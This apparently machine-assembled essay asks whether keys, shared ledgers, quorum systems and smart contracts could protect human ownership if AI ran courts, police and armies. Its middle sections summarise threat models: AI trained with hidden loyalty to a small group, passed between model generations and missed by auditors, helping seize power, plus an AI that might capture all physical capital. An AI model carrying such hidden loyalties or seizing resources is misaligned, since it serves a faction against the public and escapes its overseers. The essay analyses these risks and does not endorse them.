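# Can cryptography protect human ownership when AI runs the courts, police and armies?

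## What does enforcing ownership involve, and what would AI change?

Owning a thing means having a claim to it that other people respect or are made to respect. An enforcer is a person or machine that makes them respect it, by force if necessary. For land, houses, company shares and bank deposits, the enforcer is ultimately the state, working through registrars, judges, police officers and soldiers. Cryptography, the study of techniques for encoding and authenticating data, can back ownership in a different way. A secret number and a shared computer record can determine who is able to move an asset, without an official's approval. If AI systems take over the work of courts, police and armies, owners will depend on whoever controls those systems. Some writers hope that cryptography could protect owners instead.

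Suppose Alice owns a flat and one bitcoin. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose coins exist only as entries in a record shared by many computers. To take the flat, a stronger party has to remove Alice and keep her out. It can occupy the flat without changing the paperwork, though changing it would help with selling the flat later. To take the bitcoin, the party needs a number that Alice keeps secret. Even an army would have to find a copy of that number or make her reveal it.

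### Record, control and benefit

Ownership normally combines a record, control and a benefit. The record shows who the owner is. Control is the power to decide what happens to the asset, such as who lives in the flat, whether to sell it or whether to knock down a wall. The benefit is what the owner gets from it, such as shelter, rent or the sale price. Alice can lose any of these separately. Squatters can take control of her flat while the registry still lists her as the owner. A letting agent who keeps her rent takes the benefit, and she may not notice for years.

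With the bitcoin, the record and control are almost the same thing, because the entry is the asset and whoever can produce the right authorisation can move it. But Alice can't eat a bitcoin or live in it, so to benefit from it she needs somebody who will give her bread or money in exchange.

The same split appears in the debate about how to share wealth once machines do most of the work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens, as opposed to income from it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could take over most human jobs.) A universal basic income pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares and can act as a shareholder. Universal basic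 capital gives citizens shares in their own names, along with the votes and dividends.

Trammell and Ho report a common worry that the cash-only version relies on the state continuing to support people whose labour has become nearly worthless. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution perhaps partly because cities and literacy helped workers to organise and strike, but strikes have little force when robots do the work. Trammell and Ho reply that this worry may be too fatalistic, since essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and the elderly. That is a fair point about how societies behave now, but those countries have human police forces and many of the recipients vote, so their example is weak evidence about a world in which neither fact matters.

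Replacing cash with shares doesn't remove the need for an enforcer. A share is an entry in a register, and the company pays its holder because a court would otherwise make it pay. Control begins to rest on something other than legal title only at the far end of Trammell and Ho's scale, where citizens get a physical means of directing or disabling their machines.

### The people behind the flat

Suppose the stronger party starts with a forged deed. The forgery works only if a registrar accepts it. If the registrar does, or if the party skips the registry and moves in, Alice goes to court, where a judge has to decide who owns the flat. Police officers or bailiffs then have to go there and enforce the judgment. They can do so only if nobody resists them with greater force, which is why the army backs the police even in countries where soldiers never take part in evictions.

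This chain works for Alice when the stronger party is a private gang. If it is the government, or somebody who has captured the government, the same chain carries orders against her, and her protection is that the people at each link can refuse. A registrar can decline to enter a transfer she never signed, a judge can throw out the claim, and the officer sent to her door can leave without carrying out the order. None of them has to be unusually brave, and they usually don't have to refuse at all, because a ruler who expects refusals doesn't issue the order.

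South Korea offers a recent example of soldiers hesitating to carry out an order, though the order concerned a parliament rather than a flat. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes soldiers hesitating in front of citizens who blocked them with bare hands. The delay gave lawmakers time to gather and vote down martial law, which ended about six hours after it began. According to the newspaper, the paratroopers belonged to a generation that grew up on films and novels about the country's earlier military rule.

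Other people in the same chain obeyed. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, because he had carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful. It also reports that lawmakers had to break through a blockade of soldiers and police to hold their vote. So refusal is an unreliable check, and many governments have found people willing to confiscate homes. The Korean case suggests that the check can work without everyone refusing, if enough people slow down at the right moment.

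The people who enforce ownership also judge one another's actions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, gives the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims legislative and executive powers. The military would be unlikely to back such a court. Soldiers follow a judge's order partly because they can tell an ordinary ruling from an absurd one, and would stop obeying if the rulings became absurd enough.

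### What automation removes

Forethought points out that even dictators need other people to carry the rifles, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and that this spreads power around. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of that work. It need not have the mixed allegiances of the people it replaces, since its developers could train it to be loyal, only in the sense that it follows one person or a small group above everyone else. A ruler with such a workforce wouldn't have to persuade, pay or frighten anybody into taking Alice's flat.

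Forethought doesn't expect this by default. It predicts pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments, where scrutiny will be heavy, but it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. Leaders have an interest in obedient systems and the authority to demand them. A war or an emergency can rush deployment. And the correct behaviour is hard to write down, because laws, orders and norms conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. If such a robot came to Alice's door with an eviction order from the president and an injunction from a judge, it would do whatever its training happened to favour, and copies of it at other doors would probably do the same. A human officer could stall, call a superior or ask a colleague.

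The loyalty might also be hidden. An executive at an AI company could have the company's internal systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that, until models with this loyalty were running police and military equipment. Testers might miss it, particularly if the company's AI were much stronger than the auditors' tools. Forethought, writing about coups in April 2025, assumed AI far more capable than the systems available then, including AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons design, planning and hacking. But taking property requires much less than a coup does, and Forethought notes that loyal AI in the civil service alone, without robots in the army, could help a government target its opponents.

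Automated enforcement could also help owners whom the law favours. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that human institutions detect and punish only some violations, since people have limited attention and limited staff. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale might catch nearly all of them, and so could protect Alice's flat from burglars better than any police force in history. The article treats this "perfect enforcement" mainly as a danger, however, because it would crush resistance to unjust laws as efficiently as it crushed burglary, and would give great legal power to the humans who control the agents. Those humans could use the same agents to take Alice's flat.

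Anthropic is trying to put the refusals back in. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its Claude models should behave, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The document flatly forbids help with severe and flagrant attempts to seize power, but leaves lesser cases, presumably including an unjust eviction, to Claude's judgment.

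A customer may not accept such refusals. According to University of Oxford (2026) commentary, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026 because the company would not let the Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Unlike a human soldier's conscience, an AI system's refusals depend on what its developer chose to train, and a government that dislikes the choice can press the developer or look for another. Forethought proposes further safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, but somebody has to keep those in place too.

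All of this assumes that a human gives the orders. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper on taxes and transfers, mentions that a sufficiently capable AI might instead disregard human property rights, capture all physical capital and set human incomes at whatever level it liked, perhaps zero. Redistribution policy would then be irrelevant, and the rest of the paper's analysis assumes that this doesn't happen. That is a reasonable limit for a survey of policies, but it means that every policy in the survey depends on someone else having solved the problem of enforcement.

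### Why usable claims matter for the longer run

Whether human ownership is enforced may also affect how much influence humans keep over the long-run future. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a future that humans share with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. If the assumption holds and humans start with 99% of the resources, they might hope to keep about 99% of the influence just by having their own AI systems copy whatever works. In the discussion under the post, Christiano gives the example of people asking their AI to earn them a profit and to make sure they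 stay in control of the business and its earnings. Staying in control requires an enforcer, or some substitute for one. If Alice's AI builds her a fortune but the machines that guard the factories ignore her title to them, she has a record of ownership but no influence, and copying good investment strategies won't help her. The researcher Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that the "assumption" is better understood as a goal that people would have to work to achieve. Keeping human claims usable seems to be part of that work.

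### Keys, ledgers and smart contracts

The cryptographic alternative starts with a setup program that generates two numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see (Garfinkel, 2021, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*). Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

The pair makes digital signatures possible. Call Alice's private key *r*, her public key *u* and a message *m*, for instance "move my bitcoin to Bob". A signing algorithm takes *m* and *r* and produces a code, the signature:

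*s* = Sign(*m*, *r*)

A checking algorithm then takes *m*, *s* and *u*, and returns "yes" only if the signature came from that message and the private key that matches *u*. If somebody changes "Bob" to "Boris" in the message, the check fails. Bob can run the check himself without learning *r* or asking a bank whether Alice has the money. The check establishes that somebody used Alice's key, but not that Alice wanted to sign.

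A signature alone doesn't stop Alice from signing the same bitcoin over to Bob in the morning and to Carol in the afternoon. To prevent that, people need one agreed history, which they can keep in a ledger, a shared record of who holds what, copied across many computers. A blockchain is a ledger that groups records into blocks. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code called a fingerprint. Each block has a header that contains the fingerprint of the block's own records and the fingerprint of the previous header. Changing an old entry therefore creates a mismatch, and hiding it would require rewriting that block's header and every later one. Validators, the computers or operators that help decide which transactions enter the ledger, follow a fixed procedure to agree on a single version. Bitcoin's procedure has been running since 2009 and lets any computer in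 the world take part.

Governments can use some of these tools for ordinary records. In 2008, Estonia began protecting certain kinds of government documents with a service that links fingerprints in this way. A land registry could do the same, and Alice could then prove to anyone that someone had tampered with her entry. If she had been evicted, though, the proof alone would not get her back into her flat.

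A smart contract is a program on a ledger that moves assets automatically when coded conditions are met. Alice could place the equivalent of her bitcoin on a suitable ledger under a program that releases it to her sister if Alice signs nothing for a year. No executor or probate judge is involved, and because the ledger already contains all of Alice's signatures, the program needs no outside evidence that she has signed nothing. Garfinkel also describes smart property, which are devices with electronic parts that make their ownership easier to transfer. An example would be a front door that opens only for the current owner's key, which would work well against intruders unless they had a drill.

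### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

Enthusiasts often call such arrangements self-enforcing, and the term covers two different situations. In one, breach is technically impossible. Without *r*, the stronger party can't produce a valid signature for Alice's bitcoin, however many soldiers or robots it commands.

In the other, breach is perfectly possible and doesn't pay. This is the older meaning, from economics. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, describes agreements in which no outsider steps in and each party decides alone whether to carry on. A party stops if and only if

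gain from stopping now > expected present value of the gains from continuing.

The parties themselves also judge whether a violation has occurred, as Telser notes elsewhere, since there is no referee to ask.

To apply this to the flat with invented numbers, suppose the stronger party collects 10 a year from Alice in taxes as long as it leaves her alone, and discounts the future at 5% a year. Leaving her alone is then worth 10 / 0.05 = 200. The flat would fetch 230, but seizing it costs 80 in wages, bribes and trouble with reluctant officers, so seizure yields only 150 and Alice stays. If automated enforcers cut the cost of seizure to 20, seizure yields 210 and Alice loses the flat, even though the law and her title haven't changed. This kind of protection lasts only while leaving the owner alone is worth more than seizure, and AI could change that.

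Real ledgers mix the two. Garfinkel observes that cryptocurrencies and smart contracts depend partly on economic incentives, which is why some engineers prefer to call them "cryptoeconomic". Forging Alice's signature is impractical for anyone, but validators could ignore her valid signature or agree to rewrite the history that includes it. They hold back largely because honest work pays better. So her bitcoin is protected partly by the same kind of calculation that protects her flat.

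Suppose AI systems do the work of courts, police and armies, and whoever directs them, a person or an AI, wants what Alice owns. Every enforcer she might call on would then answer to the taker. Keys and programs might still protect some of her ownership, either by making it technically impossible to take or by making the taking not worth it for the taker. Which parts of her ownership (the record, the control, the benefit) could they preserve, and for which kinds of asset?

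## How can a key and a shared ledger secure a claim without a court?

The forged deed in Alice's case works only if a registrar accepts it, so one way to protect the record is to build a registry in which no official has the power to accept a forgery. The computer scientist Nick Szabo designed one in *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority* (1998), about ten years before Bitcoin. He was concerned that in periods of instability or oppression, people have often lost land because somebody forged or destroyed the public records. Reconstructing those records afterwards is slow and unreliable, and he cites scholars who used old phone books to help resettle Kosovars. He argued that copying paper records into one central online database could make things worse, because electronic records are easy to lose or forge and most attacks come from insiders.

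### A registry without a registrar

In Szabo's design, people who want to keep track of some kind of property form a "property club". Each member runs a server that holds a full public copy of the titles. A title names the property, gives the current owner's public key, and carries the previous owner's signature. The previous owner's title was signed by the owner before them, and so on back to the first allocation.

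To sell her flat to Bob, Alice signs a message containing the title and Bob's public key. Anybody can check her signature and every earlier one in the chain. The stronger party could bribe every member of the club and still lack the current owner's signature, which it needs to add the next link.

The members vote only on whether each transfer followed rules that they fixed at the start. Szabo calls the club a "constitutional microdemocracy", with the emphasis mostly on "constitutional". If a majority breaks the rules, the losing members can leave, take a copy of the titles and open a new registry. Buyers and lenders can then check the signatures and the voting record themselves and use the registry of the group that kept to the rules. This works roughly like an appeal court, provided that leaving is easy. Szabo therefore advises people to use different clubs for different kinds of property.

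Szabo writes that getting people to respect the recorded rights is outside his inquiry. Armed men can still take the flat, although an accurate record would remain "a thorn in the side of usurping claimants". An enforcer may also be needed to settle who owned the property at the start. If Alice and a rival each claim the same land and sell off parts of it, two incompatible sets of titles will grow, and Szabo expects whoever enforces property on the ground to settle eventually on one of them. The design is much stronger for things that exist only as entries, such as internet names or digital money, where he argues the protocol can do all the enforcing.

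### The arithmetic of honest servers

Szabo wanted three guarantees: Alice can transfer her title to only one buyer, the servers can't forge a transfer, and they can't block one. Signatures fully prevent forgery, but the other two guarantees depend on how many servers misbehave. For those two, Szabo relied on Malkhi and Reiter's *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, a 1997 paper from AT&T Labs. "Byzantine" servers may do anything, including sending different false information to different people.

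Suppose the club has 101 servers, of which up to 25 are malicious. If every transfer needed the agreement of all 101, one bad server could stop all business. If it needed only a handful, Alice could record a sale to Bob with one handful and a sale to Carol with another. The solution is a quorum, a group large enough to act for the whole club. For *n* servers with up to *f* malicious ones, Szabo (1998), in *Quorum Systems*, gives the size as

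*q* = (*n* + 2*f* + 1) / 2, rounded up.

If 25 of 101 servers are malicious, *q* = (101 + 50 + 1) / 2 = 76. Any two groups of 76 share at least 76 + 76 − 101 = 51 servers. At most 25 of those 51 are malicious, so at least 26 are honest.

Suppose one quorum has recorded Alice's sale to Bob, and Carol then asks a different quorum who owns the flat. At least 26 honest servers will report the sale to Bob. Carol ignores any answer that fewer than 26 servers give, since 25 dishonest servers could have made it up. She then takes the most recent of the remaining answers.

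If all 25 malicious servers stop responding, the remaining 76 are exactly enough for a quorum, so the registry keeps working. Malkhi and Reiter proved that a system of this kind exists if and only if *n* > 4*f*, so a club with 100 servers couldn't tolerate 25 malicious ones.

If 26 of the 101 servers refuse to handle Alice's transfer, the remaining 75 are too few to form a quorum. About a quarter of the servers can therefore stop her from selling her flat, though even all 101 together couldn't sell it without her signature. She can publish her signed message elsewhere to prove that the registry ignored her, and hope that the honest members leave and set up a new registry.

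Szabo's essay on titles mistakenly tells Alice to send her message to 2*f* + 1 servers, which is 51, and Bob to check with 51. They each need 76; 51 is the size of the overlap between quorums. Two groups of 51 out of 101 may have just one server in common, and if that server is malicious, Alice can sell the same title twice.

Malkhi and Reiter show that signatures can reduce the number of honest servers needed. A malicious server can hide a signed record but can't invent one, so a single honest server in the overlap between quorums is enough to reveal it. The requirement falls to *n* > 3*f*, which lets a system of 101 servers tolerate 33 bad ones. But this result assumes that the people sending the messages are honest, and Alice may be trying to sell her flat twice. To handle dishonest users, Malkhi and Reiter return to the larger quorums and have servers tell one another what they have received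 before recording it. An honest server will repeat only one version of a given update, so Alice can't get "sold to Bob" through one quorum and "sold to Carol" through another as the same update.

The figure of 25 is an assumption, and attackers could exceed it. Malkhi and Reiter point out that servers under one administration or with identical software may be compromised together. Their method lets a designer plan for this by sorting the servers into clusters. With five clusters, the system can survive the corruption of any one of them. If each cluster were a country, a government that sent police or robots to every server on its territory would corrupt only one cluster, and the registry would still work as long as the other four countries did not interfere.

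### Replacing the list of members with a cost

Somebody has to decide who runs the 101 servers, and they can admit 26 friends. Letting anyone run a server doesn't solve this by itself, because one person could connect a million computers and outvote the rest. Bitcoin deals with this by counting the work computers do instead of the number of computers.

*Blockchain Technology as an Institution of Property* (Ishmaev, 2017) describes the process. Alice broadcasts a signed transaction, and miners gather it with others into a block. To get the block accepted, a miner has to find a version of it whose fingerprint has a required form. Fingerprints are unpredictable, so miners can only try one version after another, which uses electricity. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and receives a reward in new bitcoins. Everyone else can check the answer almost instantly, and they start work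 on the next block.

If two versions of the history compete, the software follows the one with the most computing work behind it. An attacker who wants to remove an old payment must therefore redo the work for the block containing it and all later blocks, faster than the honest miners can extend the original. Someone with more than half of the network's computing power could do this. Ishmaev reports that most observers think the computing power would cost more than the double spending would bring in. That loss is more likely to deter a thief than an attacker with a political motive.

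Mining also makes it harder to block a transaction. In the registry, 26 refusing servers stop Alice completely. Miners with 26% of Bitcoin's computing power can only delay her, since any other miner can include her transaction. A block appears about every ten minutes, so her average wait rises from ten minutes to 10 / 0.74, or about 13.5 minutes. To shut her out for good, the refusing miners need a majority of the computing power, and they must also reject other miners' blocks that contain her transaction. The disadvantage is that a Bitcoin payment never becomes completely final. Each new block makes it harder to undo, and people receiving large sums often wait for six blocks, about an hour.

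Ethereum, the best-known ledger for smart contracts, switched in 2022 from mining to proof-of-stake, which makes participation costly by requiring validators to lock up coins as a deposit. The software picks validators to propose blocks, with a chance proportional to their deposits, and others vote on the proposals. A validator who signs two conflicting versions of the history loses part of the deposit. Splitting one deposit among a thousand computers brings no extra votes.

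The same quorum arithmetic applies to Ethereum, which counts deposited coins instead of servers. A block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it, so a group with more than a third can delay finality by not voting. The protocol then gradually reduces the deposits of validators that don't vote until the others hold two-thirds of the total again.

In either system, Alice doesn't need permission from an official in her own country, and an official can't stop her by raiding a single office. Cato Unbound's *Change the Incentives, Change the World* (2017) lists the practical benefits of blockchain applications: they are hard to shut down, they work across jurisdictions, and in theory anyone with a computer and an internet connection can use them.

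### A loan without a bailiff

Once a ledger can hold assets securely, programs on it can hold them too. Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, traces the idea back to the vending machine, which takes coins and dispenses a drink without a shopkeeper or a judge. The machine works as long as the cash inside is worth less than the cost of breaking in.

A loan shows what a smart contract can do. Suppose Alice owns a coin that exists only on a smart-contract ledger, and that it is worth 150 units of another currency on the same ledger, called credits here. Bob is willing to lend her 100 credits until 31 December in return for 105. They agree on a program that works like this:

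1. Alice sends her coin to the contract and Bob sends 100 credits. If either of them fails to do so within a day, the other can withdraw.
2. When both deposits are in, the contract pays the 100 credits to Alice and keeps the coin. Neither of them can move it now.
3. If Alice sends 105 credits by 31 December, the contract passes them to Bob and returns her coin. Bob has no further claim on it.
4. If she doesn't, Bob can send a message after that date which makes the contract transfer the coin to him.

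Szabo described the same logic in 1997 for a car loan. The lender has an electronic "back door" that opens only if the borrower misses payments and closes permanently once the loan is paid off. In a simpler version in his title registry, the borrower and the lender share the key that controls the title, and the final payment moves the title to a new key that only the borrower holds.

Everything the contract has to check (two deposits, a payment and a date) is on the ledger, so nobody has to testify. But the contract doesn't make Alice repay. If her coin falls to 80 credits, she is better off keeping the 100 she borrowed and letting Bob have the coin. Bob then loses 20 credits plus the interest, and the contract gives him no claim on her wages or her flat. Lenders on ledgers protect themselves by demanding collateral worth much more than the loan, so this kind of credit mostly helps people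 who already own something. Many contracts also sell the collateral when its price drops too far, but they need a price from outside the ledger to do this.

Blocking does more damage when there is a deadline. If validators hold up Alice's payment until after midnight on 31 December, she loses a coin worth 150 over a debt of 105. A judge might excuse her. Szabo thought smart contracts should allow for hardship, but they can allow only for hardships that their programmers foresaw.

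### Property without law

So far the code has protected Alice against people who want what she has. Some legal scholars think it can also create new kinds of rights. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while a property right binds everybody, including later buyers who have never met its holder. Because property rights bind so many people, legal systems usually recognise only a few kinds.

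*Property Without Law* (Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, 2026) argues that smart contracts let private parties get around that list. For example, an artist may want 5% of the price each time a picture changes hands. European Union law gives artists a resale royalty, which starts at 4%, falls in steps for more expensive works and is capped at €12,500. United States law doesn't, but an American artist can put the royalty into the first sale contract, along with a clause requiring the buyer to impose both terms on the next buyer. If the first buyer resells without those terms, the second buyer owes the artist nothing, and the artist can only sue the first buyer for damages.

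Now suppose the picture is an NFT, or non-fungible token, a unique ledger entry that here represents a piece of digital art. The artist can write the royalty into the token's code so that each sale pays the artist automatically and passes the same terms on to the next owner. No buyer can leave the clause out, and prospective buyers can read it on the ledger. A promise between two people now follows the asset from owner to owner, as a property right would, though no legislature has created such a right.

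Bechtold and colleagues find the same pattern in business. A lender could make the token for a factory machine impossible to transfer without the lender's approval, but someone could still take the machine itself away. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on smart contracts, can prevent members and members' personal creditors from withdrawing the shared funds, a protection that normally requires company law. But DAOs can't give their members limited liability, because the code controls only assets on the ledger. Courts tend to treat a DAO as an ordinary partnership and make the token holders pay its debts from their other possessions.

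The royalty idea was tested on OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace during the boom of 2021–22, which offered artists a standard contract with resale royalties. Buyers avoided the royalties by putting the NFT inside a new token without the royalty clause and selling the new token on a platform that charged no fees. The royalty code ran only when the original token moved, and the original stayed inside the new one. People do something similar when they sell the company that owns a house, so that the land registry still shows the same owner.

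According to Bechtold and colleagues, OpenSea stopped collecting royalties in February 2024 because of this loophole, the collapse of the NFT market and pressure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A newer standard, ERC721-C, can block a token from trading on marketplaces known for avoiding royalties. The article says it is too early to tell whether this will work. But somebody has to keep the list of acceptable marketplaces and decide whether to add new ones, which looks like a small version of the judging the contract was meant to replace.

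The wrapping trick let the seller and the buyer avoid a duty that the artist had placed on later owners, and both gained from it. No one lost an NFT to it. Keys seem to be much better at keeping strangers away from an asset than at making other key holders pay what they owe. So Alice's control of a coin is safer than any payments she expects from other people.

Removing the court also removes its discretion. Bechtold and colleagues mention Californian courts in the early twentieth century that stopped enforcing old restrictions on land where the neighbourhood had changed so much that enforcement would have been oppressive. A smart contract would have gone on enforcing them. Normally a person who hasn't received what they were promised has to sue, but once code has carried out the promise, the person who made it has to sue to get the asset back. Bechtold and colleagues conclude that the state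 will still have to close loopholes and restrain abuses. That is reasonable for artists and lenders in a working democracy, but it doesn't help Alice if she needs protection from the state.

### Is a blockchain an institution of property?

Ishmaev argues that the Bitcoin ledger is already an institution of property, alongside the legal one. He tests it against criteria from the legal philosopher James Penner, who holds that property is a right to exclude others from a thing, grounded in our interest in deciding how to use it. The thing must also be separable from its owner, which is why a good singing voice isn't property. Ishmaev adds a requirement from Hegel that other people recognise the thing as the owner's.

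Bitcoin does well on all three. Nobody without the key can spend the coin. Alice can pass it to Bob unchanged, even by handing him a piece of paper with the keys on it. Everyone who uses the ledger accepts the same record of who holds what. In Ishmaev's view, the main difference from law is that the ledger makes interference by other people impossible, whereas law only forbids it. He treats the US government's seizure of bitcoins from the operators of Silk Road, an online drug market, as a case of poor security. He writes that an owner who keeps the keys offline and their real name separate from the coins could enjoy "pretty much absolute ownership", as long as the necessary infrastructure exists.

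If validators refuse to process her transactions, Alice can still exclude everyone else from her coin, but she can't use it. Penner's account starts from the interest in using things, and a coin that even its owner can't move serves that interest badly. Other users may also recognize that the coin is Alice's, but this doesn't oblige any of them to sell her bread for it.

Ishmaev's best evidence is that the institution has survived some large failures without legal support. The exchange Mt. Gox had been handling about 70% of bitcoin trading when it went bankrupt, and its clients lost roughly $470 million. Bitcoin kept running, but that didn't get the clients their coins back, so the ledger's survival doesn't guarantee a particular owner's safety. Ishmaev thinks it is too early to say whether blockchains can replace legal property, and he claims only that they can work alongside it.

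### Cryptocommerce and AI participants

In the most ambitious version of the idea, humans and AI systems deal with one another through smart contracts. Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson imagine such an economy in *Gaming the Future* and call it cryptocommerce. Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Peterson co-founded, and Miller works at the smart-contract company Agoric.

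Foresight Institute's *5. IMPROVE COOPERATION*, a book chapter, argues that legal systems help people cooperate without violence but struggle to protect them from the system's own officials. Courts are also too expensive for most disputes, so strangers in different countries keep to simple deals, often with a credit card company carrying the risk. A shared ledger gives them a neutral place to put their assets while they deal. Many computers whose operators don't trust each other repeat the same calculation and compare the results, so no single operator can quietly change the outcome.

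The authors don't expect to automate everything. Their model for the rest is AMIX, an online market for information designed in the 1980s. In their example, Barbara asks whether a shared office in Palo Alto would be a good business and puts the fee into the system in advance. A consultant sends an answer. If Barbara does nothing for thirty days, the consultant gets the whole fee. If she objects, the dispute goes to arbitrators both sides chose beforehand, who can change only the part of the fee that was due on acceptance. Under a paper contract, the consultant would have to chase Barbara for the money, but here she has to act to avoid paying. The arbitrators still use human judgment, but they don't need a bailiff, because the money is already in the contract.

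Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the chapter on AI, predicts that AI systems would want to take part. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by specialising and leaving some work to those who give up least by doing it. If each AI is a small part of a large economy, it also has a reason to support the rules that let it draw on everybody else's work. On this view, people wouldn't need to know what AIs ultimately want, because an AI that tries to gather resources does no harm if it can get them only through deals that the other side accepts.

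AI systems might even be better than people at keeping agreements. Two open-source agents could read each other's code and predict what the other would do. The authors worry that AIs might use this ability to cooperate with one another more effectively than humans can, and leave humans behind.

In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of the book, Duettmann (2024) adds that cryptocurrency is a useful testing ground because thieves attack it constantly and insecure software fails quickly, so the software that remains has survived real attacks. That survival is a good reason to prefer old, heavily attacked code to new code, but it is weaker evidence that the code would withstand attackers far more capable than any it has faced.

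The authors acknowledge that their case depends on no party growing so large that the rest of the world isn't much bigger, because the expectation of voluntary dealing can then break down. They also write that intelligent machines able to act physically must be in a position to keep one another in check. But Alice's problem arises when one party directs the courts, the police and the army, leaving nothing to keep that party in check. Cryptocommerce offers owners a way to trade where control of force is already divided among many parties, but it doesn't create that division.

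Other Internet's *Crypto's Three-Body Problem* argues that attempts to build incorruptible institutions, from DAOs to would-be crypto states, have largely failed because their designers worked with code and markets and neglected law and social norms. Miller and his co-authors could reply that it is early, since they say today's smart contracts may be as far from mature cryptocommerce as the first computer networks were from the web.

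The ledger must also stay outside any single party's control. The paper expresses confidence that it will, but a footnote concedes that miners have held back transactions for their own advantage and that mining has become more concentrated. The paper predicts that competition will keep such delays short, because a miner who turns down Alice's fee leaves it for a rival. This requires that rivals remain free to process her transaction and collect the fee.

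## Who can overrule the ledger?

Alice needs her signature to move her bitcoin, but a valid signature isn't enough. Miners have to include it in a block, their machines need chips, electricity and a network connection, and other people's software has to keep treating the coin as hers. With some other assets, a company or a committee can act without her signature.

### What a majority of validators can do

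Miners with most of Bitcoin's computing power can block Alice's transactions and replace recent blocks, but they can't create extra coins for themselves, because everyone else's software would reject any block that included them. If the stronger party took control of most of the mining, it could freeze her coin but would still need her key to take it.

Replacing recent blocks mostly hurts people who have just received a payment. Suppose Alice sells her car for a bitcoin and waits the customary hour before handing over the car. The buyer controls most of the computing power and has secretly prepared another version of that hour's blocks, in which the same bitcoin went to another of the buyer's accounts. When the buyer publishes this version, everybody's software switches to it because it took more computing work to produce, and Alice is left without the car or the bitcoin.

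Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculates what it costs to make this unprofitable. Let *p* be the reward for each block, *N* the amount of honest computing power, and *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes or so that a block takes. Anyone can start mining, so people keep joining until their costs use up the reward:

*N* × *c* = *p*

An attacker needs *A* times as much power as the honest miners, where *A* is more than 1, and needs it for *t* blocks. The attack doesn't pay if it costs more than the value *V* that the attacker stands to gain:

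*A* × *t* × *N* × *c* > *V*

Since *N* × *c* equals *p*, this becomes

*p* > *V* / (*A* × *t*)

An attacker has to outdo only the miners who are working at the time, so miners must receive *p* for every block even though the attacker gains *V* only once.

In Budish's main example, the attacker spends coins for an hour and each seller waits an hour before delivering. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power (*A*) and lasts about 14 blocks (*t*), so *A* × *t* is about 20 and miners must earn at least a twentieth of *V* per block. Deterring an attack worth $1 billion would take $50 million per block. At 144 blocks a day, that is $7.2 billion a day, or $2.6 trillion a year.

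Bitcoin's actual reward is far smaller. Since April 2024 each block has brought its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $175,000 at early December 2026 prices, plus some fees. By the same formula, that deters only attacks worth less than about $3.5 million. Sellers can make attacks harder to profit from by waiting longer. If the attacker's spending and the sellers' wait add up to a week, deterring a $1 billion attack costs about $48 billion a year, which is still a lot for a payment system that takes days to settle. The formula also overstates Bitcoin's security in one respect, since a successful attacker collects the rewards for the replacement blocks. Budish shows that under ideal conditions for the attacker, those rewards cover the whole cost of the attack.

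Budish argues that nobody has attacked bitcoin this way because mining machines are good for little else. If an attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, the attacker's machines would become nearly worthless, and that loss could be a thousand to ten thousand times larger than the cost of running them for a few hours. The prospect of that loss doesn't deter a government that wants to be rid of bitcoin, or a speculator who has bet on a crash. *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025), a talk by the retired software engineer David Rosenthal, cites an estimate that the hardware needed to control a majority of bitcoin's mining power would cost about $6.77 billion. Rosenthal doubts that anyone could buy so many machines, because one company, Bitmain, dominates their manufacture. A government could instead requisition the machines on its territory.

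Ethereum can confiscate an attacker's deposit, which makes an attack much more expensive. Budish reports a proof, from work with two computer scientists, that a protocol of this type can punish an attacker without hurting honest validators only if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the deposits and the network delivers messages reliably. An attacker above two-thirds controls the punishment procedure, so Budish concludes that the law then has to step in.

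Budish's criticism applies to ledgers that have no help from the law. Today's ledgers do have that help, since somebody who attacked Bitcoin from a warehouse in Texas could expect the FBI to investigate. Budish compares a ledger without legal help to a bank that relies entirely on guards at its door, whereas ordinary banks need few guards because they can call the police. If the stronger party directs the police, Alice has only the ledger's own defenses.

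### Pools and their suppliers

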